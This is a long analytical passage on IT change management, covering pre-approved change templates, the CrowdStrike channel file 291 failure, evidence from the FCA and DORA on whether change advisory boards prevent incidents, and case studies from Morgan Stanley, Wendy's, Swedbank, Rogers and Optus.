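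The missing value made no difference for months. A field can hold a specific pattern or a wildcard, which matches anything, and every instance in that period had a wildcard in field 21, so the sensor never needed the value. The automated tests, built on a set of 12 cases, all had a wildcard there, as did the first instances CrowdStrike released to customers, which The Hacker News (2024) dates to March and April. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), these instances "performed as expected in production."

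One of the two instances released on 19 July had a specific pattern in field 21. The automated validator compared it with the definition, which had 21 fields, and passed it. When Windows next reported named-pipe activity, the sensor tried to read a 21st value beyond the end of its list in memory. This crashed the whole machine, because that part of the sensor runs inside the operating system's core. By 29 July about 99% of Windows sensors were back online.

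CrowdStrike's preliminary review, reprinted in the magazine Intelligent Tech Channels, gives three reasons for releasing the new instances: the testing before the first release, trust in the validator, and the earlier successful deployments. A change authority might cite the same reasons when approving a template. But the clean-record calculation applies only to runs of the same kind, and no earlier run had used field 21. Successful runs with a wildcard in that field, however many there were, could not have lowered the bound for a specific pattern.

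A template that limited each field to the kinds of value already in use would have sent this instance to review. Review alone might not have caught the fault, since a reviewer would have seen a sensible pattern in a properly defined field and a pass from the validator. Running the new instance on a single test machine with some named-pipe activity would have shown the fault at once. The first use of a new kind of value therefore needs a trial run, however long the template's record. CrowdStrike couldn't have restricted engineers to old patterns, because these updates have to describe new attacks, but it could have tracked which fields had only ever held wildcards.

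One of the company's first repairs was a limit of this sort, which made the validator accept only a wildcard in field 21 and so protected sensors that still supplied 20 values. The company also corrected the sensor to supply 21. On 25 July it added a check that stops the sensor reading past the end of its list, and promised these fixes for all affected Windows versions by 9 August. From 27 July its build tools compared the number of fields in each definition with the number of values supplied, and found no other form with the mismatch. A further check in the validator was due by 19 August.

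CrowdStrike also changed its release process. It now tests every field of every form with something more specific than a wildcard. It previously stress-tested one instance of each new form and relied on the validator for later ones, but now it tests each new instance before release. It then sends instances to successively larger groups of machines, waiting at each stage to gather data, and can roll them back if problems appear. Customers can choose where and when they receive this content. The company also hired two outside security firms to review the sensor's code.

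### Approving the template and using it

At the Louisiana Office of Technology Services, the service's owner reviews a draft procedure and a change control group then approves it by email. Miami University requires approval from the proposer's manager, followed by a discussion at the next CAB meeting. At the University of Texas at Austin, only a CAB approver can modify a proposal once it has gone to the CAB, which guards against late edits by the submitter. Approving a template replaces hundreds of later decisions, so the board can justify spending longer on it than on any of the individual changes.

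The benefit of pre-approval to engineers varies by organization. In Austin, a normal change must be on the change calendar for five business days, while a standard change needs no lead time. At VCU Technology Services, a pre-approved change skips the CAB but still needs its own request and otherwise follows the normal change process. In Louisiana, engineers must announce standard changes to the service's users and settle any concerns before they begin. This restores some of the schedule checking lost through advance approval, but delays the change.

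Every run of a standard change still needs a record. The University of Central Florida requires one before the work starts, which is safer than asking for it after the engineer has moved on to other work. Austin exempts automated changes from the process if they meet the criteria for a standard change. This avoids a lot of paperwork, but somebody then has to keep the automation's logs, and those logs have to contain whatever an investigator or auditor will need.

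### Failure, renewal and retirement

Someone has to review the records, because otherwise a template's clean history means only that nobody complained. At Travis County, a technical board reviews routine changes for success and failure and for "appropriate use", which catches engineers who use a template for a job it wasn't meant to cover.

In Travis County, a routine change loses its status if it fails even though the engineer followed the documentation. To regain it, the team must update the documentation, note what has changed and submit the procedure as a new routine change, which requires three more clean runs. A procedure therefore doesn't lose its status because an engineer departed from the documentation, but the rule invites an argument after every failure about whether that happened. If competent engineers keep misreading a step, the fault is in how the step is written.

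The statistics don't support automatic withdrawal after a failure. A template with one failure in 200 runs has a 95% upper bound of under 2.4% on its failure rate, which is far better evidence than the three clean runs that would restore it. But the failure may show that a condition the template assumed no longer holds, which a count doesn't capture. A sensible response is to suspend the template the same day, handle the work as normal changes, and find the cause. The template can return unchanged if the cause was a faulty cable, but if the team had to alter the steps, the count should start again because the old record belongs to a different procedure. Louisiana's Office of Technology Services comes close to this, with a root cause analysis and a revised procedure after any incident.

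Some templates become unsafe without any change failing, for example because the network around the firewall changes or the engineer who understood the checks leaves. An expiry date forces someone to review the template, but the software may not supply one. In *Do Standard Change templates have a valid to date OOB?*, a 2022 thread on the user forum of ServiceNow, which makes software many IT departments use to track changes, someone wanted templates to go back to the CAB after 12 months. The person who replied knew of no built-in field for this, and suggested adding a "valid to" date and a report of templates due to expire within 60 days. In *Standard change review*, a 2023 thread, one user needed quarterly reviews, and another described sending a template back to the CAB if any change made with it had failed in the past six months.

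An approver who renews a template by only rereading the document will find very little, since the document hasn't changed. The approver should also check the year's change records for how often engineers used the template, which values they entered and how many runs they had to back out. From the scanner template's records, the approver would learn that all sixty rules came from the lower half of the address range. This matters because nobody has tried the upper half, just as nobody had tried CrowdStrike's field 21.

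ServiceNow's *Modify or retire a standard change template* explains that when the owner edits a template, the software creates a new version once the edits are approved. Old versions are worth keeping because an investigator may need to know what the procedure was when an engineer followed it. To retire a template, the owner enters a business justification, and engineers can then no longer create changes from it. Changes already made from the template stay in place. If the shop moves to a new stock system and retires the scanner template, the sixty firewall rules added under it remain until somebody removes them.

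## Reviewing normal and emergency changes, and whether boards prevent failures

Once a team has templates for its routine jobs, it only needs individual reviews for changes like the online shop's new database engine, whose outcomes are hard to predict from earlier work. In many organisations, a change advisory board (CAB) reviews these changes. Boards take up senior people's time and can delay finished work for days, so it matters whether they prevent failures. One regulator and several groups of researchers have studied this, and their results are less conclusive than people usually suggest.

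### How a board handles a normal change

Most of the work comes before the meeting. The database team submits a request that describes the work, the systems it touches, the test results, the timetable and the back-out plan. Boards usually set a deadline for submitting requests. *DevOps and CAB* (Stanke and Elemary, 2023) describes a board at the hamburger chain Wendy's that met on Tuesdays and Thursdays. A team had to file its paperwork 24 hours ahead or wait for the next meeting. The time between the deadline and the meeting lets the change manager send back incomplete requests and show the complete ones to people who might spot a problem, such as the finance staff whose month-end report draws on the old database.

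At the meeting, the team presents the change and answers questions. Swedbank gives its change advisory board unusually specific duties, according to *Remark and administrative fine* (2023), a decision by Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen. The board must consider what would happen if the change failed (including the effect on online and mobile banking), whether the date clashes with salary payments, and what the bank has done to reduce the risk. At the shop, these questions might reveal that the team has picked the night before a sale, or that nobody has timed how long it takes to copy new orders back to the old engine.

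The board can support the change, attach conditions, ask for more work or move the date. The change authority, which is often the board itself, then decides. A sensible condition for the database would be that the team returns to the old engine at a fixed time, say 3.30 in the morning, unless every order has copied across. This is much easier to agree on at a meeting than on the night, when people have been working for five hours and think they need only another twenty minutes.

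The change then goes on the change schedule. If the engineers have to depart from the plan during the work, they should go back to the change authority, because it approved only the original plan.

In the post-implementation review, someone checks that the new engine does what the team promised in its request, that no incident traces back to it, and that the timetable was realistic. For the database, the review should stay open until the first month-end report has run. Successful changes need reviewing too, because the next team needs to know if the migration took five hours instead of three.

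### Approving an emergency change

When the shop's server failed on a Friday, the on-call engineer had to find the fault and choose the smallest change that would get orders moving again. In a two-minute call, she needed to tell the operations manager what she was about to do, what it could make worse and how she would undo it. A colleague should also read each command before the engineer runs it, since people make more mistakes under pressure and the check takes seconds. If the decision is too big for one manager, the emergency CAB can join the call.

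The person making an emergency change should note each step as she takes it, because a list written at the time is more reliable than one reconstructed later. Afterwards she completes the change record and supplies the assessments she skipped, as she would under FedRAMP's emergency rule.

Unlike with a normal change, the reviewers then ask whether the change really was an emergency, which tests someone should now run, and whether the fix should stay. Suppose the engineer switched off a security check to get the server running. A manager who signs the form on Monday can easily accept that permanently while thinking only about whether it was acceptable for one afternoon. If the reviewers don't want to keep the fix, the team submits a normal change to replace it.

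### The FCA's million changes

The largest set of figures comes from a 2021 review by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom. The FCA studied how these firms change their technology. It collected 18 measures for 2019 from 23 firms (eight wholesale, eight retail and seven insurers) and complete change and incident logs from four more. It also used questionnaires and workshops, and analysed more than a million changes to production systems.

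| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Share that caused an incident |
|---|---|---|
| All types | Over 1 million | 1.6% |
| Major | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |

Major changes, which firms consider high-risk or high-impact, usually need approval from management and the board, yet they caused incidents more than twice as often as changes in general. The FCA also found that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that the boards at some firms rejected no changes all year. It concluded that this "raises questions over the effectiveness of CABs as an assurance mechanism", and critics of boards have quoted it since.

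The higher failure rate doesn't show whether the boards helped, because firms send them their most difficult changes. People at the FCA's workshops blamed the failures on the complexity of major changes and the difficulty of breaking them into smaller pieces. The FCA didn't compare similar major changes with and without a board, which it would have needed to do to measure the boards' effect.

The boards may also have had very little time to review each change. If the 68,000 major changes came from 23 firms, each firm made about 57 a week on average. A single two-hour weekly meeting would allow about two minutes for each change, including the time to explain it. The FCA doesn't say how many boards each firm had or how long they met, but a firm can do the same calculation with its own figures.

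The 1.6% covers every type of change, including major ones, so it isn't a failure rate for standard changes and can't serve as a benchmark for a template. In a heading in its summary, the FCA says major changes were twice as likely to cause an incident as "standard changes", but in the text below it compares them with all other types. Excluding major changes leaves about 11,000 incidents among some 930,000 changes, or 1.2%, but that rate still combines standard, normal and emergency changes.

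Even the number of incidents is uncertain, because the main text gives 13,767 and an annex refers to nearly 20,000. The smaller figure fits the rest of the review. The FCA says 14% of these incidents affected customers, which is about 84 for each of 23 firms and close to the average of 80 it reports. The larger figure may include the four firms that supplied full logs, but the FCA doesn't explain the difference. If a million changes led to 20,000 incidents, the overall rate is about 2%.

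Emergency changes made up 3–5% of the total, but almost 20% at some firms. The FCA found that firms with more outdated technology tended to make more emergency changes and to have more of them go wrong. Where the share was high, some emergency changes may also have come from engineers using the emergency route to avoid the queue.

That would help explain the 1.5%, which is surprisingly low for work done in a hurry. If a firm labels ordinary changes as emergencies, the success of those changes improves the average. The FCA offers two other explanations: staff may be especially careful in an emergency, or they may not open a new incident when one is already open for the same problem. In the second case, a failed repair would not appear in the figures.

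### Reading a high approval rate

A board can approve more than 90% of changes and be reviewing them carefully. If 6% of proposed changes would cause an incident, a board that foresaw every incident would still approve the other 94%.

Suppose three boards each receive 1,000 proposals a year, 60 of which would fail as first written, and each board turns down 60. The first rejects requests with missing paperwork, which is unrelated to risk, so it stops only about four bad changes, by chance. The second has good judges and turns down 40 of the 60 bad proposals, along with 20 sound ones. The third also checks only paperwork, but its teams expect hard questions, so they find and fix 50 of the 60 bad proposals before the meeting.

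| | Rubber stamp | Good judges | Good preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals that would cause an incident if approved | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| Proposals turned down | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Bad proposals among those turned down | 4 | 40 | 1 |
| Incidents from approved changes | 56 | 20 | 9 |
| Approval rate | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Share of approved changes that cause an incident | 6.0% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The third board gets the best results although it finds almost no problems in its meetings. To find out which kind of board she has, a manager should look at how many requests teams withdrew or revised before the meeting, what the board asked them to change, and why it refused requests. The FCA did not publish this information.

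Boards that rejected no changes in a whole year are harder to defend. They might record deferred changes as postponements rather than rejections, or they might only be setting dates. The FCA suggests that many boards perform a "flight control" role, which would mean mostly deciding when changes go ahead rather than whether they should. A board that does this can be useful, but a firm that relies on it to catch bad changes has a gap in its controls.

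If the third board's benefit comes from teams expecting questions, one well-informed colleague could perhaps ask those questions the same afternoon, without a meeting.

### The case against outside approval

The argument that boards do no good comes mainly from two publications, the book *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, and DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019). DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) is a research programme, now at Google Cloud, that has surveyed software professionals since 2014. In DevOps, the people who write software and the people who run it share responsibility for writing and running it. DORA grades software teams by how often they release, how long finished code takes to go live, how quickly they restore service after a failure and what share of their changes fail.

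*Accelerate*, which draws on the surveys from 2014 to 2017, reports that organisations where someone outside the team approved changes, such as a manager or a board, released less often, took longer to release and were slower to recover. Their changes failed no more or less often than those of other organisations. Yates, in *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, a post on a deployment software vendor's blog, quotes the book's verdict that outside approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all", on the reasoning that it slows delivery without preventing failures.

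The 2019 survey had almost 1,000 respondents. Respondents whose organisations required an outside body or a senior manager to formally approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be "low performers". DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failures. It did find support for the idea that extra approvals slow the process down, so teams release larger batches less often, and larger batches fail more. People who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group, whichever kind of process they had.

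The 2.6 figure doesn't separate slow delivery from failed changes, because DORA formed its groups from all four measures together. Two of those measures are about speed, which a twice-weekly meeting reduces almost by definition. The low performers also reported that 46–60% of their changes failed, against 0–15% in every other group. One sentence in the report describes the earlier research as finding a *negative* correlation between heavy approval and failure rates. Taken literally, that would mean boards prevent failures, but it is presumably a slip, since the book reports no correlation.

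DORA's failure percentages are also hardly comparable with the FCA's 1.6%. DORA asked people to estimate what share of changes to the main application they worked on degraded the service and then needed repair. The FCA counted incidents against change records across whole firms, where many changes are tiny.

### What the correlations can't settle

DORA surveyed people at a single point in time, so its data can't show whether a board was set up before or after an organisation's changes began to fail. Its 2019 report says that organisations often respond to problems with releases by adding approvals. If so, boards will look harmful even where they help. Suppose 12% of one company's changes fail, it sets up a board, and the rate falls to 8%. Another company, with a simpler system, has never had a rate above 5% and has no board. A survey taken at that point would find a higher failure rate at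 the company with the board, even though the board had cut its failure rate by a third.

The same difficulty affects a finding that favours formal control. The FCA reports that firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old had a smaller proportion of incidents from changes. Stable arrangements may well help, but a firm that has just had a bad outage is also more likely to have reorganised.

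DORA also didn't use a random sample, so the 3% margin of error in its report doesn't apply. It promoted the survey through mailing lists and social media and asked people to pass it on, and it acknowledges that this probably reached mostly organisations already familiar with DevOps. The answers are opinions, too. Toby Weston of Deutsche Bank, which ran DORA's survey internally, says in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* that experienced teams may judge themselves more harshly while less mature ones overrate their abilities. An organisation with a board may also know about more of its failures because someone has to record them.

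In *The New Change Management*, the analyst firm Forrester objects to how people use *Accelerate*, because that research tested who approves changes and not whether an organisation should have a change process at all. Forrester's own survey found that effective change management was strongly associated with better availability, while sending every change to a board had no relation to availability, business results or failure rates. The first result may be partly circular, since people who have had few outages will tend to call their process effective. The second agrees with DORA's findings and is a good argument against boards that review everything, but it gives little evidence about boards that review only the riskiest changes.

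The FCA review found that firms making smaller, more frequent releases had better results, as DORA would predict. Part of the difference could come from how failures are counted, because the FCA's measures include incidents per change. If one release contains ten alterations and one is faulty, the failure rate is 100%. Releasing them separately gives a rate of 10%, with the same fault and perhaps the same outage. But smaller releases do make the fault easier to find, and the FCA also considered the severity and duration of incidents.

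Firms that did more of their software work in the DevOps style, however, had a slightly higher failure rate. The FCA rightly says that its sample of 23 firms was too small for a definite conclusion, and its findings about frequent releases and long-standing governance are based on the same firms. The Team Topologies article, co-written by a software vendor, cites the review as showing that DevOps practices are associated with successful changes but omits this result.

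DORA seems to have done little since 2019 to settle the matter. As of June 2026, its guidance on change approval still rests on the 2019 findings, and Nathen Harvey, who leads the programme, repeats the 2.6 figure in the Team Topologies article. Later DORA surveys have looked at related questions. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2023* (2023) found that teams with faster code reviews had 50% higher delivery performance, though DX's *2023 DORA Report*, a newsletter article, quotes Harvey's advice not to speed up reviews that are already fast. In *DORA 2025*, a look back on that year's research, Harvey (2025) writes that AI increases the rate at which teams deliver software but often reduces stability. AI also adds to the number of changes that somebody has to review.

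Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020), a separate survey, similarly found that firms with the most effective change management relied on automated testing and deployment and had approval processes that were less rigid and much less manual. This finding is also a correlation, and both companies sell automation.

This evidence makes it hard to justify sending every change to a board. Nobody has shown whether boards prevent outages when they review a few difficult changes properly.

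### Peer review and automated evidence

DORA recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change while the team is developing it, with automated tests to catch what the colleague misses. The colleague knows the code and reviews a small piece of it, whereas a board member may see forty unrelated requests. If the software platform blocks any release that lacks a second person's approval, the review also separates author from approver and leaves a record for the auditor. Automated checks can enforce other limits, for example by blocking any change that would raise computing costs above a set amount, even if a colleague has approved it.

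The FCA counts peer review, along with manual testing, among the practices prone to human error. A reviewer on the same team may also share the assumptions and deadline of the change's author. Two database engineers could both approve the shop's migration without either knowing about the month-end report.

The best-documented replacement for manual approval is at the bank Morgan Stanley. Gus Paul, who helped build it, described the old process in his conference talk *Automated Change Management* (Paul, 2022). An engineer there found that putting one line of code into production took 81 steps, three tickets in the bank's task tracker, a change record and about four hours of effort spread over two business days. Up to seven or eight people had to approve. Paul used to join a call at two every afternoon to explain the next day's changes to someone who always approved them. The bank had added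 approvers one at a time after particular incidents and never removed them.

Change authors assessed the risk by answering eight questions, and they did it so often that they gave the same answers every time. On average, a finished change waited three and a half days for approval and went live half a day after getting it.

Paul's team replaced the eight questions with a score that software calculates from records the bank already had. The inputs include the size of the change, how long it takes, whether the deployment is automated, the evidence from testing, how critical the system is, and the system's history of incidents and failed deployments. The team tested its rules on more than 200,000 past changes, gave more weight to factors associated with incidents, and dropped the rest. A change that scores below a threshold is approved automatically. People still approve the requirements and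 the code, but one colleague from the team is enough. Riskier changes go to human approvers, who then have more time for them.

The pilot ran in the second half of 2021 and covered 1,500 changes to 58 systems. None of them caused an incident. At the bank's usual rate of about 1.5%, about 22 would have, so luck can't explain the result. Selection might explain a lot of it, because only changes with low scores took the automatic route, while the 1.5% covers changes of every kind. Paul doesn't give the incident rate for similar low-risk changes under the old process, which would be the fair comparison.

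The pilot does show that automatic approval of these changes was safe. None of the 1,500 changes failed, which by the formula for clean runs puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 0.2%. This result applies only to systems like the 58 in the pilot, out of about 3,500 at the bank, and it covers only incidents, meaning stability problems. A change that ran smoothly but calculated a customer's fee wrongly would not have counted as a failure.

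The new route was also fast enough for urgent work. One product owner found a bug in an important compliance system at 5.57 p.m., and the fix was live by 6.42 without any emergency procedure. Changes to that system used to take two weeks. This supports DORA's advice to make the ordinary process quick enough to use in an emergency.

A senior colleague objected that teams could game the score. Paul replied that he wanted them to, because a team that automates its deployments to get under the threshold has made its system safer. Automation does have that effect, but a team can also lower its score by submitting one large change as ten small ones.

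Wendy's went further in removing approval. Hany Elemary, a consultant who was principal architect of the chain's digital ordering platform, says in his talk with Stanke that changes which took a day or two to write needed at least three more days to go live. An earlier audit was a bigger obstacle than the company's lawyers and managers, because the auditor had certified the old process in wording that named a particular tool. Changing the wording took two and a half months.

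Wendy's then loosened the process in four steps. First, it set up a smaller board of people who knew the system, any two of whom could approve a change in a chat channel at any time. Next, it let teams release standard changes without asking for approval. After that, teams announced significant changes in the channel and went ahead if nobody objected within about half an hour to an hour. Finally, teams released changes first and told the group afterwards, relying on their ability to roll back.

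Elemary reports 14 serious incidents in 2021, 13 in 2022 and two in 2023 up to his talk that autumn. The drop is too large to come from the missing months alone, but a new team had also taken over and reorganised how it worked, so we can't tell how much the new approval process contributed. The figures do suggest that removing the board's approval did no obvious harm. That may be enough reason to remove it for a restaurant ordering system whose teams can reverse a release quickly, but doing so would be reckless for a change that can't be reversed, such as the shop's script for deleting dormant accounts.

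### The Swedbank change that skipped its board

According to Finansinspektionen's decision, Swedbank changed one of its most critical systems on 28 April 2022 without following its own change process. The bank had to report information under new European Union sanctions by 27 May, so it adapted an existing function of the system. Someone made a manual error when setting the parameters. The system supported 49 important services, including online and mobile banking.

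About 1.7 million deposits to 1.1 million accounts were held up, and almost 960,000 customers saw the wrong balance. About 160,000 couldn't make payments, in a country that uses almost no cash. The repair caused further faults, delaying 2.1 million payments and crediting some cash deposits twice, which led customers to spend money they didn't have. The bank considered the technical errors fixed on 4 May, six days after the change.

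The board should have assessed this change because it took place outside the bank's regular service window, but nobody sent it to the board. There was also no formal request, risk assessment, recovery plan or formal approval. The supplier that had built the system had expressed doubts about the change, and the bank didn't tell it that the work was going ahead. The reporting deadline was four weeks away, so an emergency did not explain these omissions.

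The board might not have prevented the outage, because a board doesn't normally check parameters one by one and this one could have missed the error. It would have been much more likely to catch the problem with the date, because its instructions required it to consider when people receive their salaries, and the change went in just as most Swedes were being paid and settling their bills. It should also have noticed that there was no recovery plan. Swedbank said that ignoring the process probably slowed its analysis of the fault and made the effects worse.

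Swedbank argued that its procedures were adequate and that several layers of staff and outside auditors checked whether people followed them. The regulator answered that good procedures weren't enough, because the bank also needed controls to make sure people used them, and in this case none of those controls detected the lapse. It fined Swedbank 850 million kronor, out of a maximum of 7.1 billion, and treated the violation as a single event.

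Checking change records for the right approvals can't reveal a change that has no record. To find one, somebody has to start from the system and match each alteration to a record. A stronger control is to have the system block any change that lacks an approved record, and Swedbank began building a function to enforce its process this way after the incident. The shop could do the same with its firewall, as long as the on-call engineer can bypass the block in an emergency and doing so alerts someone.

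### What is left for the board

When peer review and automated checks cover the details of most changes, a board can concentrate on what a single team can't see. DORA recommends that boards keep teams informed about each other's work, help them improve their processes, and weigh business decisions that trade speed against risk. Forrester found that organisations adopting faster ways of working still considered their change process essential for coordination.

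The FCA review supports this. When the FCA asked firms what made a project risky, the most consistent answer across all sectors was dependence on other projects. A peer reviewer on the database team has no reason to know that the network group plans to restart a switch the same night. A board that spends its meeting checking the next fortnight's schedule for clashes, paydays and sales is more likely to notice the conflict than one that goes through requests in the order they arrived.

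Yates suggests that one or two board members review low-risk and medium-risk changes at eleven every morning, leaving the weekly meeting for the difficult ones. He would exempt a change from board review if the team's recent failures are within an agreed limit, a colleague has reviewed the code, and the change has passed its tests and goes out through an automated pipeline. These exemptions would give the board more than two minutes for each remaining change.

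Neither peer review nor a risk score covers suppliers' changes, because the customer's staff don't write them. According to the FCA, third parties accounted for 18% of the incidents that financial firms reported to it in 2019, and 22% of those came from changes the third parties had made. Most firms in the review didn't track such changes, and they said suppliers often failed to mention them. A board can't approve a supplier's work, but it can get advance notice written into the contract and add the dates to its own schedule.

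## How approved small changes add up to a large unreviewed one

A change advisory board that reads the next fortnight's schedule can spot two jobs that clash on the same night, but it is much less likely to notice that a system has changed a great deal over a year through small, individually approved alterations. This is accumulation, in which authorised changes move a system away from its reviewed baseline, the last state that a change authority examined as a whole. An auditor who samples that year's change records may also miss it, because each change was properly approved.

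Small approved changes add up in several ways. Teams split large changes into steps. Reviewers compare each step with the one before it, and risk ratings fall as steps succeed. Changes made close together interact, and people take some small risks so often that one of them eventually goes wrong. Unrecorded alterations also change a system, but all of this can happen without them.

### Splitting a large change into steps

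Some splitting is deliberate. Suppose the online shop has a template for giving one supplier computer access to the stock server, with a limit of five uses a day. A new supplier wants access for forty computers. A single request for all forty would go to the board, which might ask whether the supplier needs that much. If the engineer uses the template forty times, she finishes in eight working days without going to the board. Splitting a change can also lower its risk score if the score counts steps, as the one at VCU Technology Services does.

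The engineer may not think she is avoiding review, because each computer does match the template. The records of her eight days look much like those of any other busy week.

More often a team splits work because the work comes in stages. Suppose the shop had replaced its database engine gradually instead of in one night:

1. Copy the data to the new engine and keep both copies up to date.
2. Let the product pages read from the new engine.
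3. Send new orders to the new engine.
4. Remove the old engine.

The team might record the last step as "remove unused database", which sounds like tidying up. But it is the only step they can't easily reverse, and it breaks the month-end report if the report still uses the old engine. Engineers tend to do preparation first and removal last, so a risky step often comes near the end of a series, when people are most relaxed.

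Each stage also leaves the shop running on a mix of the old and new designs, perhaps for weeks. After step 2, customers see stock levels from the new engine while their orders still go to the old one. If the copying falls behind, the shop sells things it no longer has. A reviewer who examined only the finished design would not have considered this risk.

### Comparing each step with the last one

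At the shop, cutting the checkout's wait for the payment provider from 30 seconds to 10 in one step is a normal change, so it needs individual review. Suppose the shop later approves a template that lets an engineer shorten the wait by up to 10% at a time. If engineers use the full allowance once a month, the wait after n uses is 30 × 0.9ⁿ seconds, which is 17.7 seconds after five uses, 10.5 after ten and 9.4 after eleven. After eleven months, the wait is below 10 seconds, and nobody has had to review the total reduction.

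Limiting the size of each change doesn't limit the cumulative change. The engineer filling in the form sees the current and proposed values, but not the 30 seconds that a reviewer last considered, so going from 10.5 to 9.4 seconds looks minor.

Watching for errors after each step is of limited help, because the changes may cause no harm until they cross a threshold. The payment provider might respond within nine seconds on every ordinary day but take eleven on the Saturday before Christmas.

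### The Rogers upgrade

Rogers is one of Canada's largest telephone and internet companies. In 2022 its mobile and fixed-line services both depended on one core network, a central set of routers (devices that direct traffic). The company began upgrading this network on 8 February, in seven phases. The first five went through without incident, according to a company letter attached to *Witness Statement of Ron McKenzie* (McKenzie, 2022) as evidence for a competition tribunal. The sixth took down the whole network on 8 July.

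The telecoms regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), had the consultancy Xona Partners investigate. It published the firm's report, *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), with the confidential passages blacked out.

Rogers used an algorithm to rate the risk of each change. It rated the first change in the series High and later ones Medium, and by the sixth phase the rating was Low. In a reply to the regulator, Rogers (2022) confirmed that the rating fell because the earlier changes had succeeded.

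According to Xona Partners, the Low rating meant that staff could make the change without closer examination, higher-level approval or laboratory testing. The consultants considered this contrary to industry practice, which is to treat changes to routing filters as high-risk and test them in a laboratory before making them on the live network.

Rogers, by contrast, told the regulator that testing, review and governance had remained "at the highest level". It said that staff had tested the network design, colleagues had reviewed the written procedure, and the change had passed full technical and business reviews. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a company can test a design without testing the exact commands for one night's work, and Xona Partners listed limited laboratory testing of configuration settings among Rogers' deficiencies. The consultants questioned Rogers over several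 rounds in 2023, but most of their information still came from the company. If Rogers' account is right, it is hardly more reassuring, because the company's fullest review would have approved the step that caused the outage.

### What the deleted filter did

Routers exchange routes, which specify where they can send traffic. Rogers' distribution routers, which sit between customers' connections and the core, held the routes to the whole internet, a list with hundreds of thousands of entries. A standard setting copied routes from that list into the one that Rogers' internal routers shared, and a filter limited which routes were copied.

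The upgrade changed how the network passed on the addresses of certain wireless DNS servers, which translate website names into numerical addresses. The new addresses were to go straight into the internal list. The filter had handled the old addresses, so it probably looked unnecessary, and Xona Partners found that staff deleted it to clean up the configuration files. But the filter had also been keeping every other route out of the list, and the setting that copied routes was still on.

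Work on the sixth phase started at 2.27 in the morning. At 4.43 Rogers deleted the filter on the first distribution router. The core began to fail within two minutes. By 4.58 the flood of routes had exceeded the core routers' memory and they could no longer process traffic. More than 12 million customers lost service, including the operator of a national electronic payment system. Rogers estimated that it completed about 60% of its usual daily number of wireless emergency calls. It credited customers with five days' fees, worth around 150 million Canadian dollars.

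Rogers told the regulator that the approved procedure included removing the filter, so the removal was not a typing error.

A cap on the number of routes would have prevented the crash. Rogers bought its distribution and core routers from different manufacturers. In the letter that McKenzie attached, Rogers explained that one manufacturer's design limits the routes that distribution routers pass on, while the other's relies on controls at the core. Xona Partners listed both limits among the safeguards that Rogers had failed to put in place. The outage therefore required a setting that copied routes, a core with no cap and a missing filter. The first two were probably also present in the earlier phases, but did no harm while the filter remained.

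### Fourteen hours to find the cause

Rogers' staff took about 14 hours to identify the cause. The network they used to manage the routers ran over the core that had failed, and most of their phones depended on that core too. At first they couldn't read the failed routers' error logs, and the company had to send people to remote sites.

Rogers had also made several changes in the same maintenance window, but never confirmed to the consultants how many. The incident team suspected two of them. One was already marked "Completed – No Issues", and Rogers later described it as preparation work that had no bearing on the outage. The other was the sixth phase, whose record was still open because the person doing the work had lost the connection and couldn't update it.

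Technicians first focused on the core routers, which had crashed, instead of the distribution routers that had flooded them. Xona Partners attributed the mistake to the missing logs and the number of changes made that night. The consultants didn't estimate how many hours each factor added. With the management network down, even a single change would have taken a long time to trace.

The more changes a team makes close together, the longer a fault tends to take to fix. If one of ten changes made in a night causes a fault and the team can't tell which, backing them out one by one takes five or six attempts on average. Backing out all ten at once is quicker, provided that no later work depends on them.

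Rogers has since replaced its algorithm. Xona Partners found that the new one would have rated the July change High, but warned that it was complex and that only use would show how well it worked. In *Telecom*, a letter from the regulator's staff, Baggley (2025) asked Rogers for a progress report by 10 July 2026. According to CRTC's *General Information*, the public index to the case, Rogers replied that day that it had put all the consultants' recommended measures in place and that they were still effective.

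### What five successes were worth

By the formula for clean runs, five successes in a row give a 95% upper bound of 45% on the failure rate. Even if all the phases had been identical, that would not justify a Low rating for work that can disconnect a country.

The phases were not identical, so most of the record was irrelevant. Suppose each phase carries a 5% risk from what all the phases share, such as the tools, the staff and the way they connect to the routers, and another 5% from whatever that phase does for the first time. Five successes might reasonably reduce the shared part to 2%. The new part is still 5%, so the total falls from about 10% to about 7%, which hardly justifies a lower rating. Rogers' algorithm treated the whole risk as shared. CrowdStrike made a similar mistake when it counted releases that had never used field 21 as evidence for one that did.

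The falling rating also removed the laboratory test, the check most likely to show that the rating was wrong. A test that reproduced the core's memory limits and the full list of internet routes would have shown the flood. As the record improved, Rogers became less likely to find out that the record was irrelevant.

Another telecoms outage also followed a run of successful changes. On 18 September 2025 the Australian operator Optus upgraded a firewall, and about 600 calls to Triple Zero, the national emergency number, failed to connect. Optus and its contractor Nokia had completed 15 similar upgrades in the previous months, according to The Nightly's *Optus triple-0 failure*. Optus commissioned a review from Kerry Schott, a former senior public official. She found that Nokia's engineers chose the wrong written procedure, one that didn't reroute traffic before isolating the firewall, according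 to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025). The 15 successes could be evidence that the upgrade was safe, but not that it was safe without rerouting. *News and Events*, from Australia's telecommunications society, TelSoc, reports that the work had a low risk assessment. It doesn't link that assessment to the earlier successes, so the parallel with Rogers' algorithm is only partial.

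### Changes that meet in the live system

Two sound changes can cause a failure that neither would have caused alone, and this is most likely when teams make them close together. Nothing published about Rogers suggests that the changes made that night interfered with each other. They only made the fault harder to find.

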